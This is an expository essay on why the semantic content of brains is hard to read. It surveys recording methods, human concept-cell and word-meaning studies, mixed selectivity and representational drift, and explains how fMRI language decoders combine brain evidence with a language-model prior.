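# Why the meaning held in brains is hard to read, and what that limits in copying the brain

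## What it would take to read meaning from a brain

To read meaning from a brain is to use physical measurements of nervous tissue to work out what information about the world that tissue holds. Neuroscientists can record brain activity, map wiring and sometimes recover the gist of what a person sees or hears, including continuous speech, but they cannot examine a brain and state what it knows. How much this matters to scientists, or to engineers who would like to copy the brain, depends on what they want from it.

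Suppose a woman remembers that to reach the bakery, she turns left at the church and then takes the second street on the right. She can walk the route or describe it from her kitchen. A scientist studying that memory might be trying to locate, decode, explain or copy it.

Locating the memory means finding where her brain stores it. The scientist learns which cells change their activity when she recalls the walk, and where damage would make her forget the route, but not whether she turns left or right at the church.

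Decoding means recovering the content from measurements, using a model called a decoder that infers what a person sees, hears or thinks from brain activity. If a decoder took a recording of a woman's brain activity and produced the words "left at the church", that would show only that the recording contains information about the route. She might use a different signal to find her way.

Explaining the memory means describing how her brain uses it. We would need to show how activity in certain cells leads her to turn left when the church comes into view, and to predict what she would do if the street were closed.

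Copying a brain means building something that does the same things. A satellite navigator can find the bakery, though its design isn't based on her brain. At the other extreme, an engineer might one day reproduce her neurons and their connections so closely that the machine also remembers the route, and still nobody would know which connections represent the church.

Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", give the example of the retina. Its output already contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, and a powerful enough decoder could extract it, but the brain has to process that output much further before it can readily use the information. They also point out that a brain state may hold relevant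 information in a convenient form and still have no effect on behaviour. A decoder would work well on such a state, but an explanation based on the decoder's success would be wrong.

Copying a system is likewise different from explaining it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

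### Content, and three ways for it to stay hidden

The semantic content of a brain state is what the state is about, such as a concept, a fact, a word's meaning or a remembered route. It need not be present. The woman in her kitchen is thinking of a church that is not in front of her, and Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists interpret some activity in mice as imagined paths that the animal has never taken through a maze. They also allow that a brain state can be about things that do not exist, such as unicorns. So a list of which cells respond to which sights and sounds, however long, would not cover everything a brain state can be about.

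A system is opaque when we can measure its parts but cannot state its content or explain how it works. A brain might be opaque for three different reasons, and better instruments would remove only one of them.

We may not be able to measure the brain in enough detail. If the route depends on a few thousand cells scattered among billions, and the instrument averages over a cubic millimetre, the data may not contain the relevant differences.

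Even if we have the measurements, we may be unable to interpret them. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and surface texture. A cleaner recording of the same cell would not show which of these it represents.

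There may also be no short account to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue this from artificial networks, in which everything can be measured. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand that code, and anyone can list every number in the trained network, yet we understand far less about what the network has become after training. Lillicrap and Kording compare this with games, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe but Go needs many, including a long tail of minor rules that still matter. The brain might resemble Go, or it might be so much more complex that no compact description exists under any realistic assumption. They conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn will prove far easier to understand than what those rules produce.

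That is a conjecture, and even if it is right, it offers little help with the bakery. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the difficulty for artificial vision. A network's architecture, objective and learning algorithm can be described briefly, but a full account must also cover the huge set of training images, and nobody knows how to summarize those. The woman's equivalent of the training images is years of walking around her own town, and even a complete theory of how brains learn would not include particulars of that town, such as the church.

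### Neurons, spikes and Marr's three levels

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and passes signals on, mostly at synapses, tiny junctions where one cell releases chemicals that affect the next. When its inputs excite it enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, including some 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum at the back of the head. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so even this basic number is uncertain. In recordings from patients, neurons in the cortex and hippocampus often average between half a spike and four spikes a second at rest, and some cortical neurons may reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

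In the 1920s, the English physiologist Edgar Adrian discovered the first piece of the neural code, the relation between patterns of neural activity and what they represent. He recorded pulses from a single sensory nerve fibre and found that their frequency rose with the intensity of the stimulus, so one fibre was enough to indicate that intensity. To study how the brain represents most of what a person knows, neuroscientists look instead at populations, groups of neurons whose joint pattern of firing may carry information that no single neuron carries.

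We could know what every neuron did and still not know what the activity was for. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, separated three levels of description in his book *Vision* (1982). The top level is the problem the system solves, which here is walking from a kitchen to a bakery. The middle level is the algorithm, the representation and procedure that solve the problem. The woman might store a list of turns, or something like a map from which she works out the turns as she goes. The bottom level is the physical implementation, the neurons and synapses that carry out the procedure.

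On an ordinary morning, the list and the map produce the same walk. If workmen close the second street on the right, only the map shows the woman another way round. Every instrument described below measures the implementation. Whether she has a list or a map is a question about the algorithm, and answering it takes well-chosen tests of her behaviour as well as data from her brain.

### What each instrument measures

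Today's methods trade off how much of the brain they cover against how clearly they show it. The table's figures for magnetoencephalography (MEG) come from *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* and *Evaluating the performance of optically pumped magnetometers (OPM)* (Sequeiros and Hamandi, 2024). The rest come from a September 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | Spatial scale | Time scale | Neurons covered |
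|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | About 1 cm or coarser | 250 to over 1,000 samples a second | Millions in each reading |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | 2–5 mm | Milliseconds | About 50,000 active at once for a detectable signal |
| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen | Usually a few mm; 1 mm at high resolution | About 10 seconds per response | Whole brain, with tens of thousands in each cubic mm |
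| Implanted electrode arrays | Spikes | Single neurons | 10,000 to 50,000 samples a second | Dozens to several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | Light from proteins that bind calcium | Single neurons | Typically 1–30 images a second | Up to about 1 million, in mouse cortex |
| Electron microscopy | Structure of dead tissue | About 10 nanometres | None | About 120,000 in the largest dense mouse volume |

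EEG and MEG record the electric and magnetic signals from many neurons acting together. Both are fast enough to follow thought, but the skull and scalp blur the EEG signal, which comes mostly from the brain's outer layers.

Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole brain and divides it into voxels, the smallest volumes the scanner measures. It measures neural activity indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen and fresh blood flows in, and the scanner detects the resulting change in blood oxygen, known as the BOLD signal. This signal takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image.

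The link between the BOLD signal and neural activity is also less dependable than the standard account assumes. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people while they did arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, performed a control task or rested. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. In one set of voxels, BOLD rose during remembering and fell during arithmetic, while oxygen use rose in both. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports a similar mismatch for glucose use, which increased in some regions where BOLD was flat or falling. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of the method, BOLD follows the signals arriving at a region's synapses more closely than the spikes the region fires.

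I would expect this to hurt explaining more than decoding.

A decoder can use a voxel whose signal falls when its neurons become more active, as long as the signal falls every time. But someone who takes that fall to mean the region switched off would be mistaking increased activity for inactivity.

Implanted electrodes detect neurons' electrical activity directly instead of inferring it from changes in the blood. Researchers assign each recorded spike to a nearby neuron and count spikes in short windows, of 5 or 20 milliseconds in the monkey recordings used in *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026). This produces a table of spike counts, one per neuron per window, with no labels for what the activity represents. In people, such recordings require surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one study that used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes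 with hundreds of recording sites, in eight neurosurgical patients. It isolated 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, which *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates can record roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons. Even the upper estimate is only about one in 70 million of the neurons in a human brain.

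Calcium imaging reaches far more cells. Researchers genetically alter an animal's neurons to make a protein that lights up when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. The glow lags behind the spikes and often merges several of them. Scattered light also limits the view to roughly the top millimetre of a mouse's brain. Voltage imaging, a newer method, is fast enough to detect single spikes and has come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, though only in short recordings. Both methods need genetic engineering and optical access to the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider optical recording of single neurons unworkable in humans for now.

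Electron microscopy is the only method in the table that shows individual synapses, so it appeals to people who think a memory such as the route to the bakery is stored in the wiring, and there is a prize for decoding a memory from preserved tissue. But the brain has to be dead, fixed and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick, and the images show little about the molecules that help set how strongly one neuron affects another. The largest human sample at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Its data took up 1.4 petabytes, and in the original release, people had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 cells. A whole human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

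### How much of any brain has anyone recorded?

No method has yet recorded a whole brain, in any organism, at the level of single neurons and single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons simultaneously. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), raises the threshold to 95% of neurons and of brain volume and reaches the same conclusion.

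The most complete recordings are of the larval zebrafish. Schons estimates that the best of them capture about 80% of its roughly 100,000 neurons, but at around one image a second, which is far too slow to separate spikes. The share is about 50% for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, about 2% for the mouse and 1% for the fruit fly, and it rounds to zero for humans. The fly has only slightly more neurons than the fish, but they are harder to record because they are small and tightly packed, and because the air-filled tubes that supply its brain with oxygen scatter the light.

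Steady engineering may make it possible to record every neuron in larval fish and flies. Schons thinks that doing the same for a whole mouse brain may have to wait until late this century, if it ever happens, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard complete single-neuron recording of a human brain as permanently out of reach. They base this strong forecast on physical obstacles: light does not travel far through brain tissue, and nobody can fill a living brain with electrodes.

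A recording that met the criterion would still omit most of the brain's chemical signals. Hundreds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that alter how neurons behave over longer periods, act alongside the spikes, and current sensors can detect only a small fraction of such signals. The recording would also be passive, and explanation requires intervention. To find out whether the woman steers by a particular signal, researchers would have to change it and see whether she still turns left. In mice, researchers can make chosen neurons light-sensitive and then switch them on or off with light. The techniques available in living people are magnetic stimulation from outside the head and electrodes deep inside it, which act on large populations of neurons at once.

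## How neurons carry the meanings of words and concepts

Much of the evidence on how single human neurons respond to meaning comes from people with severe epilepsy. Before operating, surgeons place thin electrodes in the patient's brain for a week or so to find where the seizures start. During that time, the patient can look at pictures, listen to stories and talk. The electrodes often go into the medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of each hemisphere. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and people depend on it to remember facts and events.

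### Concept cells

The idea that one neuron might stand for one familiar thing is older than the recordings. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin came up with it almost simultaneously in the 1960s. The term "grandmother cell" comes from Lettvin's example of a cell that responds to a picture of one's grandmother.

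Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found cells that came close to this. They showed eight patients pictures of people, animals and buildings and recorded from 993 units, 132 of which responded to at least one picture. (A unit is one neuron, or a few neurons whose spikes cannot be separated in the recording.) The most famous unit responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*.

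Some of these cells also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Quian Quiroga's description of a hippocampal neuron that fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. A photograph, a written name and a spoken name have no physical feature in common, so the cell's response must depend on whom they refer to. Quian Quiroga calls such neurons concept cells.

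The term suggests a neater match between cells and concepts than the recordings show. The Aniston cell stayed silent when Aniston was pictured with Brad Pitt, but fired when Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, appeared without her. The Winfrey cell responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Fewer than a hundred pictures were too few to tell whether the Aniston cell represented Aniston, the cast of *Friends* or some other grouping. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* notes that researchers still disagree about whether concept cells respond in an all-or-none way or by degrees.

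A great many neurons must respond to Aniston. If only one of the brain's 86 billion did, electrodes that sample a few dozen cells would almost never find it. The experiments therefore did not show that one cell represents Aniston by itself. Each of the cells that respond to her may also respond to other things that the patient never saw during the test.

A concept cell can also fire when its concept is not being shown. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 61 of these cells in twelve patients who were comparing pictures (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*). Thirty-three of the cells also responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else, but only if the patient had to compare it with the cell's usual concept.

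### Word meanings in running speech

Celebrities are a small part of what people know. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) examined how neurons respond to ordinary words. The 13 participants listened to recorded sentences while awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. Electrodes measured the activity of 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Each participant heard about 130 sentences containing about 460 different words.

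Jamali and colleagues used an algorithm to group the words, to avoid relying on their own sense of which words belong together. They first gave each word an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that places it near words that occur in similar contexts. The algorithm then sorted the words into nine groups, such as actions, food, animals and people's names. Forty-eight of the neurons, or 17%, responded differently to at least one group, and most of these to only one. The selective neurons averaged 0.32 in the first ten participants and 0.42 in the other three, on a scale from 0 (the same response to every group) to 1 (a response to one group alone).

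When Jamali and colleagues combined the activity of the selective cells, a decoder picked the right group for 36% of words it had not been trained on, against 11% by chance. It could sometimes tell that a word was a food, but it did not distinguish carrots from cake. Words with similar embeddings tended to produce similar firing, but the correlation was only 0.17, or about 3% of the variation. Jamali and colleagues leave open whether the same cells respond to pictures or written words, and how the brain combines word meanings into the meaning of a sentence. Cai, Kfir and colleagues have since recorded single neurons across a much larger area of the frontal and temporal cortex in people who were speaking (*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, 2026).

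The hippocampus appears to carry meaning in the joint activity of many neurons, rather than in cells that each stand for one concept. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. They treated the joint activity as a vector, a list with one number for each neuron, and tested whether words with similar meanings produce vectors close together.

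Words with more similar embeddings produced more similar neural activity when the embeddings came from the language model BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account. With Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs, words with more similar embeddings produced more different activity. The relation also reversed for words very close in meaning, even with BERT. Franch and colleagues suggest that the brain separates near-synonyms so that noise does not make it confuse them. Their conference abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much of a word's meaning the vector of neural activity carries. The Word2Vec result also conflicts with the positive correlation Jamali found using embeddings that ignore context.

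Individual neurons in Franch's recordings responded to several unrelated kinds of word. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) examines this in more detail, using 498 neurons from 15 patients who heard 47 minutes of true stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Yan and Hayden sorted the neurons' responses into 13 patterns and identified the words that drove each pattern most strongly. Those words were more alike in meaning than randomly chosen words for only one pattern, and less alike for four. Yan and Hayden call neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of word polysemantic, a term from research on artificial neural networks, where many units behave the same way.

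Yan and Hayden report that they could reconstruct many individual words exactly from the neurons' joint activity. They also simulated a population of pure concept cells and found that it did not reproduce their results. I take this as evidence against a hippocampus made up entirely of concept cells, though it may contain some. Their maps of what each neuron responds to cover 50,000 nouns, but the patients heard only 7,346 words, so most of each map is a model's prediction.

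### How much does context matter?

Jamali and colleagues found three signs that sentence context affects the response to a word. When seven participants heard the same words in random order, the cells' average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in one set of recordings and from 0.39 to 0.29 in the other. Activity differed more between words that sound the same but differ in meaning, such as "sun" and "son", than between words that sound different but have related meanings, such as "son" and "dad". The decoder was right about 26% of the time for the most predictable tenth of words, but only 10% for the least predictable tenth, which is no better than guessing. The activity of these cells may therefore depend a good deal on what the listener expects to hear.

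*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that context had almost no effect on how single neurons responded. The team, which includes Quian Quiroga, recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. For each session they chose two familiar people or places, at least one of which had already made a recorded cell respond, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the patient travels to the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the patient's colourful shirt. The patients learned the four stories and retold them 10 to 15 times.

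Thirty-three units responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of those 33, and none of the other 704, responded differently depending on the story. Using all the units in a session, a decoder identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result was the same when patients retold the stories with no picture of the person on the screen. The decoder could begin to identify the person about two and a half seconds before the patient said the name.

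Jamali's result for "sun" and "son" is compatible with this. A cell that responds to what words refer to, whatever the wording, should distinguish "sun" from "son" because they refer to different things, but respond equally to Jackie Chan in both stories because he is the same man. Similarly, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues report in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* that when people read a pronoun such as "she", it reactivates the hippocampal representation of the person it refers to. The cell can represent the same woman each time, even though the reader needs context to work out who "she" is.

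The random word lists are harder to reconcile with the idea that these cells respond to fixed word meanings, because the cells lost much of their selectivity when the words were shuffled. People may process a jumble of words less fully, which could explain the loss. Jamali and colleagues argue that attention didn't lapse, because the cells' average firing hardly changed, but I don't think that rules out shallower processing.

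Jamali's neurons were in the prefrontal cortex and Rey's in the medial temporal lobe, so these two studies alone can't show whether the difference comes from the part of the brain. But Yan and Hayden recorded in the hippocampus, as Rey did, and in all 15 of their patients the neurons' tuning to words differed more between stories than within a story. Models in which the surrounding words could change how a neuron responds to meaning also predicted firing better than models in which those words only raised or lowered the firing.

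In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked 16 patients questions such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", each followed by a pair of pictures. The question served as the context, and patients needed it to choose between the pictures. Of 3,109 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 597 responded differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. Most of the 597 did not vary with the question, and only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

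If the story had affected Rey's units as often as the question affected Bausch's cells in the same two areas, about 44 of the 704 units should have shown an effect. None did, most likely because the story never changed what the patient had to do with a picture. But some of the gap may be statistical, because Bausch ran 300 trials in a session and Rey ran at most 60. Within single sessions, Bausch's decoder identified the question only 23% to 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, but it reached 87% with cells pooled across patients. Rey's decoder used about 35 units at a time, so it could have missed a weak signal spread over many cells.

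According to *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, concept cells carry factual knowledge, and the experiments on them did not require patients to remember what happened, when and where. Rey's experiment did require this and still found no effect of context. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view to Rey in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*.

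Differences in the task, and in what each team means by "context", seem to explain more of the disagreement than differences in brain area do. Some disagreement remains, since Yan and Hayden disagree with Rey about the same structure. A next step would be to use pictures to find a patient's concept cells, then record those cells during a long story about the people in the pictures.

### From single cells to the whole cortex

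Together, these recordings cover a few thousand neurons, in places that surgeons chose for medical reasons. To see the whole cortex at once, researchers have to use methods that can't distinguish single cells. Huth, de Heer and colleagues used functional MRI to scan seven people listening to more than two hours of *The Moth Radio Hour* (*Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, 2016).

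They gave each word an embedding of 985 numbers, each reflecting how often the word occurs near one of 985 common English words. Then they fitted a separate encoding model to each voxel, weighting the 985 numbers so that the words a person had just heard predicted the rise and fall of that voxel's signal. They checked the predictions on a story left out of the fitting. They could work out from a voxel's weights which words should excite it most, and colour each voxel accordingly to produce a map.

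The map covered large areas of both hemispheres, and its main patterns were similar in all seven people. Some patches responded most to words about people and social relations, others to words for numbers, places or visual properties. Neuroscientists had disagreed about whether the brain processes meaning all over the cortex or mainly in a few hubs, and this map favours the first view. The map cannot show how context affects the brain's response to a word, because the embeddings were the same wherever a word appeared.

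A voxel in these scans measured about 20 cubic millimetres and so contained hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A voxel that responds to words about food might be full of food cells, or it might contain cells for many kinds of word, with a few more for food than for anything else. The second possibility is easy to believe because Jamali's recordings showed cells for different groups of words within one small region.

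Averaging can also create effects that no single cell shows. Many MRI studies have found that the response of the human hippocampus to an item depends on context. Rey and colleagues suggest that this happens because separate sets of cells respond to the item and to its context. If you remember meeting a friend in a restaurant and then in a park, the cells for the friend may respond identically both times, while the cells for the restaurant are active in the first memory and the cells for the park in the second. Their total activity differs, so the voxel appears to represent the friend differently in each context.

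### Cells that respond to mixtures

Mixed selectivity makes it difficult to avoid this problem by labelling the cells one at a time, even with a good instrument. A cell has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on two or more variables together.

Suppose the woman on her way to the bakery has two neurons whose firing depends on which landmark she is passing and which way she must go. The table gives the first neuron's firing rate, then the second's, in spikes per second.

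| Landmark | Turn left | Go straight on | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 5 and 5 | 10 and 15 | 15 and 10 |
| Bank | 10 and 10 | 15 and 5 | 5 and 15 |
| School | 15 and 15 | 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 |

If the first neuron fires at 10, she may be going straight on at the church, turning left at the bank or turning right at the school. Every landmark and every direction is still possible, as with any other rate of either neuron. But if the first fires at 10 and the second at 15, she is at the church and going straight on. Each of the nine pairs of rates occurs for only one combination of landmark and direction, so the two rates together identify both.

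A scientist who tested the neurons separately would probably dismiss them as uninformative. Averaged over the three directions, each neuron's firing rate is 10 for the church, the bank and the school. Averaged over the three landmarks, it is also 10 for every direction. In real data, Yan and Hayden found that about a quarter of their neurons appeared to carry no information until they allowed for interactions between a word and its context.

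The brain would also have trouble using these two neurons. A receiving neuron that only adds up its weighted inputs cannot detect the church from them, because the three church pairs average 10 and 10, which is the pair for turning left at the bank. If the weighted sum passed a threshold for every church pair, it would also pass for the bank pair.

A larger and more varied population can resolve the ambiguity of single cells that respond to mixtures of things. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing every single cell's selectivity for that aspect. They also found that a simple weighted sum can pick out many more combinations from a diverse mixture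 of cells than from specialised cells. Much of this diversity was gone on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Responding to mixtures may therefore make cells useful to the brain as well as hard to label.

### Differences between people

Neuroscientists have no general way to match a neuron in one person with its counterpart in another, and one may not exist. One of Rey's patients had a hippocampal cell whose firing rose from about 5 to 30 spikes a second when the patient saw Diego Topa, an Argentinian television host. Someone who has never heard of Topa presumably has no such cell. Rey's team also showed patients pictures of their own relatives and friends, because familiar things are more likely to produce a response.

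People are more alike at a coarser scale, as Huth's maps show. But the details differ enough that researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person.

One neuron can also respond differently to the same content in the same person. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports on a small group of people equally fluent in English and Spanish. A few hippocampal neurons seemed to respond similarly to equivalent words, such as "earth" and "tierra". But a neuron's activity generally changed with the language, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*. The geometry of the population's activity stayed the same, in that if two words produced similar patterns across the neurons in English, their translations also produced similar patterns in Spanish.

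### Representational drift

Even a complete set of labels for one person's neurons might go out of date. In representational drift, the set of neurons that responds to a thing gradually changes while behaviour stays the same. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* gives the standard example, which is place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Over time, different cells come to fire in the same spot, although the surroundings have not changed.

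Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, tracked neurons for about a month in mice that ran through a virtual maze and chose which way to turn. The link between a neuron's activity and the maze was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, and different cells became informative about the correct turn, even though the mice kept performing well.

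Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found drift in an area that receives information about smells almost directly from the nose. They recorded how neurons in mice responded to the same odours over 32 days. A decoder trained on the first day's responses performed close to chance by the last day. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stabilise the response to it. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

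Nobody knows whether human concept cells drift in this way. Rey's patients had electrodes for 7 to 10 days, and Jamali's had them only during an operation. Both periods are too short to detect the changes that took a month in mice.

Neuroscientists also disagree about why drift happens. According to The Transmitter, it may be a side effect of the constant replacement of proteins and synapses, or it may help the brain update old memories. Drift is hard to reconcile with engram experiments, in which reactivating the cells that were active during learning can bring a memory back weeks later. All eight researchers The Transmitter consulted accept that drift is real.

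The relations between patterns may survive while the cells that make them up change, which is the main argument against the pessimistic reading. In Driscoll's mice, the population had similar statistical properties from day to day, and the information it carried stayed stable for more than a week. *A hippocampal population code for rapid generalization* describes an orderly structure beneath apparently random drift in the mouse hippocampus, where groups of cells that fire together carry separate aspects of an experience. In Yan and Hayden's human data, single neurons changed their tuning from story to story, while the relations between words across the population stayed stable. This also fits the argument, though the data concern context and cover less than an hour.

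I find this reply plausible as an account of how a brain might keep its memories while its cells change roles, but it is less help to an outside reader. Suppose the patterns for two odours are close together on the first day, and two patterns are equally close a month later. A scientist couldn't be sure that these are the same two odours, because many other pairs might be just as close. The more odours she can compare at once, the fewer ways of matching patterns to odours will fit, and in a large enough set perhaps only one will. If more than one fits, she has to present some of the odours again and note which patterns appear.

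## How brain decoders recover meaning and what they add themselves

To build a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity while she hears known words or sees known pictures, and a computer learns which activity goes with which content. Because the content is known, they don't have to work out what each pattern represents from the activity alone. The decoder can then infer new words or pictures from new activity. But a modern decoder also contains a model trained on huge amounts of text or photographs, and its output doesn't show which parts came from that model and which came from her brain.

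### Decoding a story from brain scans

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known decoder of continuous language. Three people each listened to 16 hours of recorded stories in a functional MRI scanner. For each person, Tang and colleagues fitted an encoding model that predicts the activity of each voxel from a sequence of words. The same kind of model produced the map of word meanings across the cortex. This one represents words as embeddings from GPT, an early language model, so its predictions reflect context.

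It may seem odd to build a decoder around a model that runs from words to activity. But each scan blends the effects of many words, so no simple rule turns one scan into one word. It is easier to guess a sequence of words and check whether it would have produced the scans. When the person hears a new story, the decoder works through it like this:

1. A language model takes the words decoded so far and proposes likely next words.
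2. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended sequence would cause.
3. The decoder compares these predictions with the real scans and keeps the 200 sequences that fit best.
4. It repeats these steps to the end of the story and outputs the sequence with the best fit.

A separate model uses activity in the brain's speech and hearing areas to estimate how many words the person heard and when.

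The decoder gets nearly all the words wrong. Its word error rate, the number of corrections the text would need as a share of the story's length, was 92% to 94% for the three listeners, compared with 96% for text the language model wrote without brain data. The decoder does better on meaning. On a measure that compares word embeddings, its text scored significantly higher than the text written without brain data at 72% to 82% of the points in the story.

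One test story is about a woman who jumps out of a car to escape a man with a violent temper, then meets a stranger while looking for a light for her cigarette. The table pairs moments in the story with text decoded from one listener at about the same time.

| Story | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| "i see a figure up ahead" | "i saw a woman in the park" |
| "i don't have my driver's license yet" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
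| "you got a cigarette" | "asked if i wanted a beer" |
| "we're loving the nicotine" | "my husband was at the hospital for about two weeks" |

The second row is close in meaning but about the wrong person. In the third, the decoder recovered one person asking another about something to consume, but got the item wrong. The other two listeners' decoders produced a request for money at that point. The words "cigarette" and "cigarettes" occur ten times in the first 400 seconds of the story, but in none of the three decoded texts for that stretch. Those texts convey a distressed woman, a frightening man and a meeting in the street, but not what the two women were doing.

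The decoder needs a cooperative listener. Doctrow writes in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary for the US National Institutes of Health, that the decoder could not reproduce a story if participants named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story, while it played. The sound still reached their ears, so the decoder must depend largely on what people attend to and understand. This protects privacy only to a degree, because the scans may still have contained traces of the story that this decoder missed.

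The decoder also has to be trained on the person whose brain it is decoding. When Tang and colleagues applied decoders trained on other people's scans, the results were barely above chance. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that even after 16 hours of training in the scanner, the output was not always accurate. Tang and colleagues found that each additional session improved the decoder by less, so more scanning is not an easy remedy.

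### The language model's share

Combining the evidence from a scan with knowledge of language follows a rule of probability known as Bayes' rule:

P(words | activity) ∝ P(activity | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of a sequence of words, given the brain activity. The encoding model estimates the first term on the right, which is how well the words account for the activity. The language model estimates the second term, the prior, which is how probable the words are without any brain data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we can use the rule to compare two phrases without knowing the exact probability of either.

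Suppose a listener hears "left at the church". Call that phrase A, and let phrase B be "left at the corner". The activity favours A by 2 to 1. But corners are much more common than churches in the text that trained the language model, which favours B by 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives

A : B = (2 × 1) : (1 × 10) = 1 : 5

The decoder gives B five times the probability of A and outputs B, even though the brain activity correctly favored A. Someone reading the output would see a fluent phrase with no sign of this conflict.

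Better data can reverse the result. If the person hears the phrase four times, and each hearing gives independent evidence of 2 to 1 for A, the combined activity favours A by 16 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior. Researchers often average several repetitions for this reason, but they cannot do so with a thought that occurs only once.

Tang's decoder applies the rule more crudely. Its language model restricts the search to likely continuations, which the decoder then ranks by how well they fit the scans. The decoder can therefore reject an unusual phrase without comparing it with the scans.

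The prior's influence is also visible in the decoded text. Tang and colleagues had trained their language model further on Reddit comments, and one listener's decoded text includes "i know this will get buried but", a standard opening for a late comment there. Nobody in the story says anything like it. Mistakes also lead to more mistakes, because the language model continues whatever the decoder has already written. Just after the husband's two weeks in hospital, the same text describes a wife as "in surgery", while at that point in the story the two women are still smoking.

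To separate what the scans contribute from what the language model adds, Tang and colleagues had the model write without brain data and used that text as the baseline for chance. A decoder that only produced plausible autobiography would do no better than this baseline. Any improvement over the baseline comes from the scans, so even a small improvement is more informative than how impressive a decoded sentence sounds.

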